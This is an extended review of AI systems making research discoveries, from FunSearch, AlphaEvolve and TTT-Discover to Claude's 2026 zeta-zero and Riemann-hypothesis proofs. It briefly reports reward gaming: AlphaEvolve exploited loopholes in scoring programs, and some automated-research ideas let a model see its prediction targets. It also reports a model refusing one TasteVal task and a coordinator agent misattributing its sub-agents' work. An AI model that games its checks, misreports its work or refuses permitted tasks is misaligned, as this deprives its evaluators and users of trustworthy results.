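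Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. A catalogue may date a volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s can look like one from the nineteenth century. This is a particular problem for tests of scientific discovery, because major journals that began in that period or earlier went on to publish articles on relativity. The physics journal *Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798 and *Nature* in 1869, and their later articles could pass the filter if the catalogue lists only those starting dates.

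A few such articles might not enable the model to answer a question about relativity, but they could still make the right idea slightly more probable, and RL could then make it common. So even if a test finds no leakage in the base model, a discovery after RL may not be genuine.

### Weak models and helpful prompts

GPT-1900's failures are weak evidence about whether a stronger model could pass Hassabis's test, because a model that can't do school science is very unlikely to find general relativity, however it was trained. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900 scored 23.9% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, which is about what guessing would give. Talkie scored 35.6%, and a modern model with 4 billion weights scored 51.6%. Modern wording explains some of the gap, since GPT-1900's score on a different test rose from 32.3% to 36.0% when they rewrote the questions in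 the style of the 1800s.

The shortage of old text limits how large these models can grow. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Including text in more languages would help, and is necessary for physics, because much of the important work around 1900 was published in German or French.

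Reward could make up for some of the missing text. Researchers could take a model trained on old text, give it RLVR on mathematics using a proof checker that contains no physics, and compare its attempts at relativity before and after. This would test what reward adds without using a grader that has the answer, although the choice of mathematics problems could still hint at it.

Hla's prompts also supply much of what Einstein had to find for himself. They include the lift thought experiment, which contains the central idea of general relativity, an idea Einstein had in 1907. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not arrive at the assumptions themselves. A model that succeeds after reading about the lift wouldn't refute this, because the prompt already contains most of what the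 model would need to reach those assumptions.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a test that gives the AI system fewer hints. The system can request experiments, and the people running the test provide results only for those that were possible at the time. The system then has to decide which observations matter, as a scientist of the period would have had to.

Grading is difficult because people who know the outcome can read too much into a vague answer. Numerical checks, such as Mercury's orbit, help but aren't enough. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's motion by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016, which explained nothing else. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Zhang Jiaxin quotes, wants tests to consider a theory's simplicity and range as well as its accuracy. When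 he and his colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, the model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model gives hundreds of answers about light, a grader who knows about photons can pick out the one that mentions separate pulses. A physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer that answer. A stricter test would make the model choose its best answer before anyone who knows the outcome reads the others.

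## Experiments with search and reward on research problems

Tests on old text need a grader who already knows the answer, but for many open problems a short program can score any proposed solution even though nobody knows the best one. Researchers have used these scores to guide a search while a model's weights stay fixed, to train a model before it is applied to the problem, and to train it on the problem itself.

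### Search with fixed weights

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combines a fixed language model with a verifier and a store of earlier attempts. A person supplies two programs, one that scores solutions and one that is a weak first solution. In each round, FunSearch picks two stored programs, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in the model's input with the better one last. The model writes a third version. FunSearch runs it, discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score.

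To keep the programs varied, FunSearch develops several separate populations, called islands. From time to time it wipes out the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In a grid with three positions along each dimension, a cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The eight-dimensional grid has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, and the largest previously known cap set in it had 496. The researchers wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The model only had to write the function that sets the priorities. The initial version of this function gave every point the same value. With about a million samples, FunSearch found a function that produces a cap set of 512 points.

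Codey, the model behind this result, was trained on text and code, with no further training on cap sets. The choice of model made little difference as long as it was trained on enough code. FunSearch is good evidence that a model trained mainly by imitation can propose the parts of a real discovery. It also supports Sutton's view that discovery needs evaluation, since the verifier had to pick a few useful programs out of a million.

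People got further ideas from reading the programs that the search found. In a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the winning program treated the coordinates symmetrically in four groups of three, and they used this symmetry to build larger examples and improve the bound again.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

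AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop but rewrites whole files of up to several hundred lines. It typically needs thousands of samples, compared with FunSearch's millions. It uses stronger models from Google's Gemini family, which have had reward training, so its results don't show what imitation contributes on its own.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them. It improved on the best known result for about 20, according to the headline of a post by Wagner, one of the four researchers.

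For most problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for a solution rather than build one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that search broadly tend to work best early on, and those that make fine adjustments work best later.

In another mode, AlphaEvolve had to find a formula that works for every size of a problem. One such problem is to find the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions, Google's Deep Think model proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer could check. The construction improved only the smaller terms of the known bound.

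Hints from people made a large difference. In one two-dimensional problem over a field with $q$ elements, the aim was to find a set that left out as many of the $q^2$ points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, but not how to build one, it eventually found several. For $q = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, this increases the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. On an open problem, researchers cannot give this hint because they do not know what is possible.

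The scoring program also needs care because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes, for example when the program checked a condition only at selected points. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

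Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They were judging one method in 2025, and other AI systems have since solved much harder problems.

### Training against a proof checker

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep what they learn in a database of programs, so the model itself is no better at the next problem. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, uses the results of its attempts to update its weights.

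*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 3 billion weights that first learned by imitation. It learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to copy about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. People had written too few Lean problems for the next stage, RL, so a Gemini model translated about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements. Wrong translations did little harm, because the network could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them.

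AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, Lean checked the steps, and the network learned from the successes. Each step subtracted one point from the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. If a proof split into independent parts, only the longest counted, so a proof with parts of five and eight steps scored −8, not −13.

AlphaProof's success rate on unseen contest problems rose steadily from the level of the imitation-trained network. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. In the small-model pass@k experiments, by contrast, the base model often caught up when it had enough attempts. AlphaProof practised on tens of millions of problems of varying difficulty, which may be why its earlier versions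 did not catch up.

When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem, it generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before returning to the original. On two sets of contest problems, this method solved about 15 percentage points more than a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips, though it used far more computation. A hard pass-or-fail problem provides little reward to learn from, but some of its variants are easy enough to solve and so provide more.

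At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest. The result shows skill at finding proofs, but it is not a mathematical discovery because the organisers already had solutions to these problems.

### Training on a single open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model directly on the problem they wanted to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps. In each step, the model makes 512 attempts at the problem, a program scores them, and RL updates the weights. A run costs about $500.

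Ordinary RL raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Suppose the fastest known program for a task takes 2,000 microseconds. A program that takes 1,900 might need a breakthrough, yet it would earn nearly the same reward as the old one. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[e^{\beta R(y)}\right]$$

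where $x$ is the problem together with an earlier solution to improve, $y$ is an attempt and $R(y)$ is its score. A larger $\beta$ gives the best attempts more weight. For example, one model might always score 1, while another scores 2 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.2, so ordinary RL prefers the reliable model. With $\beta = 5$, their values under this formula are 5 and about 7.7, so TTT-Discover prefers the erratic one. The method adjusts $\beta$ during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives too little signal later.

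TTT-Discover also starts most attempts from earlier solutions. It chooses them with a rule like the one in AlphaGo's search, but scores each solution by the best result it has led to instead of the average. The rule adds a bonus for solutions that TTT-Discover has rarely started from.

TTT-Discover set records on most of the problems. One was Paul Erdős's 1955 question about splitting the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal sets so that no difference between their members occurs too often. People had shown that a certain constant was at most 0.380927, AlphaEvolve had lowered this bound to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. But the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the untrained model reached 0.380906, achieving more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve.

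On other problems, TTT-Discover beat the top human score in a past programming contest, by 567,062 to 566,997. It matched the best known circle packings and fell short of AlphaEvolve on one inequality. In biology, it improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed this result, warned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insight.

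The most informative experiment separates search from training. The task was to write a fast program for an operation used in AlphaFold, and the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds on the same type of chip. All six versions made the same number of attempts:

| Training during the search | Best time, starting afresh each time | Best time, reusing earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
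| RL on the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| RL favouring the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference. Adding RL on the average reward gave almost no further improvement, but RL that favoured the best attempts cut the time by another 42%. Without reuse, neither kind of training helped much. Each result comes from a single run on one task, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the large ones suggest that search and reward work much better together on this task.

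*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a later method that updates only a small model, which proposes high-level changes, and does not train the much larger model that writes the solutions. TTT-Discover needs a graded score, because if every attempt at a problem just fails, there is no basis for ranking one above another. Its designers name pass-or-fail problems as the most important direction for future work.

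### Search and reinforcement learning in AI research

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both search and RL on research into language models. They first built an automated executor, which takes an idea in plain English and returns an experimental result. A language model reads the idea and the existing code, then writes ten alternative sets of changes. If a set doesn't fit the code, the model is given the error and can revise the changes up to twice. Once the executor has a version that fits, it sends that version to a cluster of graphics chips, which runs the experiment.

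Si and colleagues gave the executor two research tasks. The pretraining task was to train a small language model to predict web text as well as possible in 25 minutes. The post-training task was to improve on GRPO as a way of teaching a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. The researchers fixed the evaluation code in advance because some ideas in early trials had let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

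The search ran for ten rounds with 50 or 80 ideas in each. At first, half of the new ideas combined earlier successes and half had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of combinations grew in later rounds. In the pretraining task, search with GPT-5 did clearly better than generating the same number of ideas independently, so the model used the earlier results.

| Task | Starting method | Best from search | Best human |
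|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining (time to reach a set loss) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human post-training score came from a Stanford class that was assigned the same task, and the 0.6-point lead is too small to mean much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning method in an early round by removing two corrections that GRPO applies to its updates and then tuning the settings. In pretraining, the search was far behind the people who compete to train this small model quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

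Some of the models' ideas closely resembled those in papers from the previous three months, although the models had no access to a search engine. This suggests that the models can propose ideas current researchers consider worth publishing. Nobody tested whether the best ideas would also work for larger models or other data.

In the RL experiment, Si and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, using the experimental results as its reward. Its average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in the post-training task and from 0.194 to 0.246 in the pretraining task. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear trend.

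The model had learned to favor safe ideas. At the start, 51 of 128 pretraining ideas were versions of two simple changes, replacing one standard layer with another and averaging the model's weights over time. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model also thought for less time before answering. Ideas produced after long thinking were more likely to fail in the executor, probably because they were more complicated, and failed experiments received zero reward.

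These zeros could explain most of the gain in the average. If every working post-training idea scored 0.45, the average would rise from 0.253 to 0.343 just because the share of working ideas rose from 56% to 76%. In that case, the model would have learned which ideas the executor could carry out, but not which were better.

The experiment does not compare search and RL fairly. The search used Claude and GPT-5, which were much stronger than the Qwen3-30B model used for RL, and their input included earlier ideas and results. The main RL runs did not include these in the model's input. Si and colleagues briefly tried adding earlier attempts, rewarding longer thinking and penalising similar ideas, but stopped when they saw no clear gain.

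*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same work, takes the flat best score as a sign of fundamental challenges in learning to generate research ideas. The TTT-Discover results suggest a more specific cause, because there too RL on the average reward without reusing solutions did almost nothing, while changing the objective and reusing solutions helped a great deal. Nobody has shown that these changes also work for research ideas, where each attempt needs its own experiment and many fail for reasons unrelated to the idea's quality.

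### Rewards learned from citations

In much of science, no program can score a result, and testing every idea by experiment would cost too much. One alternative is to predict how other scientists will receive an idea. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations for this in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected 2.1 million papers and made about 720,000 pairs from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They then used RL to train a model called Scientific Judge, which read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one paper. It received a reward when it chose the more cited paper.

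Tong and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%. The version with 30 billion weights improved on every test:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after that period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
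| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when the papers had the same author or similar topics. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, so some of what it learned applies across fields. These tests show that a model can learn to predict how scientists will respond to a paper, but not that it can tell which papers are right.

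Tong and colleagues then used a smaller Judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. It writes a group of $G$ ideas, and the Judge compares every pair. The reward for idea $i$ is its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the others earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

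For papers published after the training period, three other language models rated the trained Thinker's idea above the untrained model's 83.0% of the time. But training with an ordinary model as the judge gave a win rate of 70.5%, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from writing in a style that language models rate highly. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and in earlier studies by Si and co-workers, ideas from language models looked convincing but did badly when human researchers tried them.

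Reward can also come from a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge scores separately. Mooney and colleagues used such scores as the reward for RL on research plans, with little effect on quality. A rubric makes clear what the reward measures, but someone has to choose the criteria before seeing the idea.

Human judges also disagree, which limits how precise any such reward can be. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, choosing cases where experienced researchers tended to agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

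### Fashionable and safe ideas

Citations depend on how many people work on a topic as well as on the quality of the work. Matching papers by field and year removes some of this effect, but some topics are still more popular than others within a field. In one example, the Judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating data, partly on the prediction that many researchers would use the algorithm. The prediction was sensible, but rewarding a model for such predictions makes it more likely to propose what many people are already working on.

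Comparing ideas in pairs also favours safe ones. Suppose one idea is certain to get 40 citations, while another has a 1% chance of getting 5,000 and otherwise gets none. The risky idea gets 50 on average, but the safe one wins the comparison 99% of the time, so a perfect judge of which paper will have more citations would choose the safe idea. Scientific Thinker gets no extra reward for winning by a large margin, whereas TTT-Discover's objective gives extra weight to exceptional results.

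Delayed recognition makes the problem worse. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but they can count only those it has received so far. They acknowledge that some papers become influential late. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in a paper that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Physicists rarely cited the paper for decades, until research on quantum information made it one of the best-known in the field. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A reward based on the first ten years of citations would have taught a model to avoid both ideas.

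Waiting longer does not solve this, because a model trained on papers from 50 years ago learns what made an idea valuable then. Researchers could instead reward ideas for passing experimental tests, which can show that an unpopular theory is right. But testing Wegener's theory required evidence from the ocean floor that nobody could collect in 1912.

### Choosing experiments

Scientists can be better or worse at deciding what to try next, even when the final result is hard to score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours.

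Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding agent and limits as the models. They compared every model with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, which made little difference to the result. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

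TasteVal measures finished models and does not compare Opus 5.5 with its base model or pre-RL versions, so the result cannot separate what the model learned by imitation from what it learned through reward.

The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to decide how to measure progress. Efficiency roughly halved for both models they tested, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts also had not attempted this harder version.

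Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

A good researcher can also save time by predicting a result without running the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. A model that makes such forecasts is a kind of learned critic, but researchers can check its forecasts against actual results rather than other people's opinions.

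A model classified 540 of the AI systems' submitted solutions by originality. Many combined known methods and some changed a method's structure, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned an existing method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one, so none contained a new component either. The fixed score and 40 hours of computing did little to encourage people or models to invent something new.

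## Discoveries by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

During 2026, AI companies gave their strongest systems larger budgets and much harder problems than those in TasteVal, and the systems solved many of the problems. Each discovery is a single case with no comparison, so it can show that a mixture of imitation, reward and search can solve a problem, but rarely which of the three mattered. One of the discoveries has a detailed record of how the ideas arose.

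### Two thirds of the zeros

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the complex numbers at which it equals zero, determine the fine pattern of the prime numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann suggested that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line called the critical line. While this hypothesis remained unproved, number theorists proved lower bounds on the share of the remaining zeros that lie on the line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least one third do, and by 2020 refinements of his method had raised this to 5/12, just over 41.6%. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, raised it to 67.2% by a different method.

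According to Anthropic, the work began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to resolve the hypothesis itself. In the first session, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

Claude later reconstructed the second session from its logs in Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*. One copy, the coordinator, did almost no mathematics. It wrote briefs, and each sub-agent saw only its own brief and the files that the brief listed. Most research briefs also required a test on functions that resemble the zeta function but violate the Riemann hypothesis. An argument that proved the hypothesis for those functions too had to contain an error. Half of the sub-agents contributed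 nothing to the result:

| What the sub-agent turned out to be for | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Checking claims | 13 |
| Results on other questions | 7 |
| Material for the paper outside its main proof | 6 |
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Writing the paper and reviewing the literature | 2 |

The successful idea came from a failed attempt. A sub-agent had tried to construct a mathematical object whose existence would prove the hypothesis, but found that a related matrix had dozens of negative eigenvalues, and a proof required it to have none. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space in its main directions.) Twelve hours later, when Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinator proposed using the negative eigenvalues. If each pair of zeros off the line produced one negative eigenvalue, a limit on the number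 of negative eigenvalues would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

The sub-agent that received this brief, E2, found that the route led nowhere. In the versions of the matrix that it could calculate properly from the primes, there were no negative eigenvalues to count. It then counted the positive ones. For a stretch containing $N$ zeros, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to about $N$ and their squares to about $4N/3$. A standard inequality then limits how few positive eigenvalues, $n_+$, there can be:

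$$n_+ \ge \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \approx \frac{N^2}{4N/3} = \frac{3N}{4}$$

Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair of zeros off the line. With 100 zeros, there must be at least 75 positive eigenvalues, so at most 25 pairs can be off the line and at least 50 zeros must be on it. This proportion of one half already beat the record of 5/12. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows that E2 needed about three and a half hours and never used the internet.

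The coordinator told Sumner that the claim was probably wrong and sent it to three more copies of Claude, which refereed it without seeing one another's reports. One referee found a gap in the write-up and suggested the repair that the paper uses. Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". Hugh Montgomery had proved in 1973 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, which means they do not coincide with other zeros.

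Montgomery's argument uses the fact that $m^2 \ge 2m - 1$ for any whole number $m$. The coordinator passed this on to a new sub-agent, along with a recommendation to try a method that turned out not to work. The sub-agent ignored the recommendation and proved a version of Montgomery's inequality for matrices:

$$r \ge 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,P + 4\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q - 4b - \lVert P+Q \rVert^2$$

Here $P$ is the part of the matrix that comes from zeros on the line, and $r$ is the number of distinct zeros there. $Q$ comes from the zeros off the line, which come in pairs, and $b$ is the number of pairs. tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, and the last term is the sum of the whole matrix's squared eigenvalues. With 100 zeros, the first three terms come to at least 200 and the last to about 133, so at least 67 zeros are on the line. The run crashed four minutes after saving the five-line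 proof of this inequality. The coordinator restarted the run from its files, and the sub-agent finished the argument in eleven minutes.

All three of Sutton's steps appear here: sub-agents produced variation, referees and numerical tests evaluated it, and files kept what survived. But the referees had the same weights as the sub-agents they judged, and no proof checker was involved at first. These learned critics found a real gap, though they could not settle whether the results were correct. One referee gave the two-thirds theorem only about a 40% chance of being right, and a later proof in Lean removed that doubt.

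The record is better evidence of who did what than of why an idea occurred. Claude wrote the record without human editing, and the published transcript of E2 omits the model's thinking. The coordinator's summaries credited two contributions to the wrong sub-agent, and these errors were corrected using the logs. It is also unclear from the logs whether the coordinator's idea about negative eigenvalues was prompted by claims it had read at the start of the session.

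Claude describes the new ingredient as a linear-algebra reading of other people's calculations. The calculations with primes come from Montgomery and from recent papers by Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh. Enrico Bombieri had connected negative eigenvalues with zeros off the line in 2000, and Goldston and Suriajaya had asked in print what would follow if someone could remove the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's proof. The result therefore mainly combines known ideas, using one new inequality to join them. It is also a small new method, since it works for a related family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but it cannot get beyond about 68.2% with the same information about the zeros.

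### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude by other means. He was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had examined the August paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

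Alpöge contributed much more mathematics than Sumner had. He planned to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov limited how many points a curve can have by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each point. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points. Repeated zeros can be detected using a function's derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear what could take the derivative's place for the primes.

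By Alpöge's account, he had two ideas working together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation in number theory. Claude then took over much of the work. They used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift doing the job of one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most, and that he has little mastery of the theory behind it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

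This account is less reliable than the August logs because it rests on Alpöge's memory and on a timeline that Claude compiled, parts of which Alpöge says he could only paraphrase. It still suggests that a person supplied the analogy and the model produced much of the machinery.

Nobody yet understands the whole AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it has about 60,000. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version in 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has used AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the language of ordinary number theory, but it depends on thirteen statements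 that it does not prove outright.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison works well in one respect, since the result of the game showed that the move was good whether or not anyone could explain it, and Lean has likewise shown that the proof is correct. But mathematicians also hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them ideas to use elsewhere, while a move only has to win one game. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description of the proof sounds like a new connection. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, judges the proof too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas of wider use.

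### New constructions and new answers

The best evidence for a new construction is an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 among hundreds of other results. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that distinguishing puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. Under the same condition, the conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee better approximate solutions to many practical optimisation problems than the standard methods do.

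Researchers usually attack such problems by writing each value in a redundant code, so that a test reading only a few positions will catch most errors. The classic "long code" uses $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bits to record one of ten values. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, different from both the long code and the later short code. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her remarks in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

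These text messages are from the first evening and concern a paper she could not read without an AI's help. Still, she knew the earlier attempts well enough to recognise a borrowed code. She also thought a more natural code might work, so the strange one may be unnecessary. For now, it is an original way of answering an old question, and other proofs will have to use it before it counts as a concept that a field builds on.

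The proofs that VP ≠ VNP are important mainly for their answer. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a large matrix. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Changing the sign looks harmless, but mathematicians know fast ways to calculate only the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. For an $n \times n$ matrix, they show that the number of operations must be at least about

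$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} \;\text{(Anthropic)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{c(\log n)^{5/4}} \;\text{(OpenAI)}$$

where $c$ is some positive constant, which can differ between the two proofs. Anthropic's bound equals $n$ raised to the power $c(\log n)^{1/3}$. This power rises from $2c$ when $n$ is about 3,000 to $3c$ when $n$ is about 500 billion. It grows slowly, but it eventually passes every fixed power of $n$, which is enough to prove the conjecture. The best known method needs about $2^n$ operations, so the true difficulty may be far greater. Many experts saw the problem as a step towards P versus NP, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the consequences for that question as open.

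*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page paper on the problem that Claude wrote and Anthropic posted in early December. Every square matrix of complex numbers has at least one direction that it maps into itself. The problem asked whether something similar holds for every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Claude constructed an operator for which it fails. Decades earlier, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators on less well-behaved spaces, but nobody had built one on a Hilbert space.

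In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. AI results had helped to resolve 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than people had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The AI share was lower even though counterexamples might seem to suit AI particularly well, because a system can try many candidates and a program can often check them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports one such case, in which Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials.

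This count measures how many famous questions have answers. It cannot include a question nobody had asked, and it gives a proof that combines known techniques the same weight as one that introduces a new theory.

### Judgements that came too early

Several well-known assessments of AI's originality are older than the results that would test them. In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues judged that AlphaEvolve, a single search method, mostly finds constructions already within reach. Byrnes remarked in spring 2026, before the zeta, Unique Games and Riemann results, that mathematicians saw no useful new frameworks from AI. Gowers wrote that August that models had not overtaken people in every aspect of mathematics. The Unique Games proof came two months later, and the Riemann proof a month after that.

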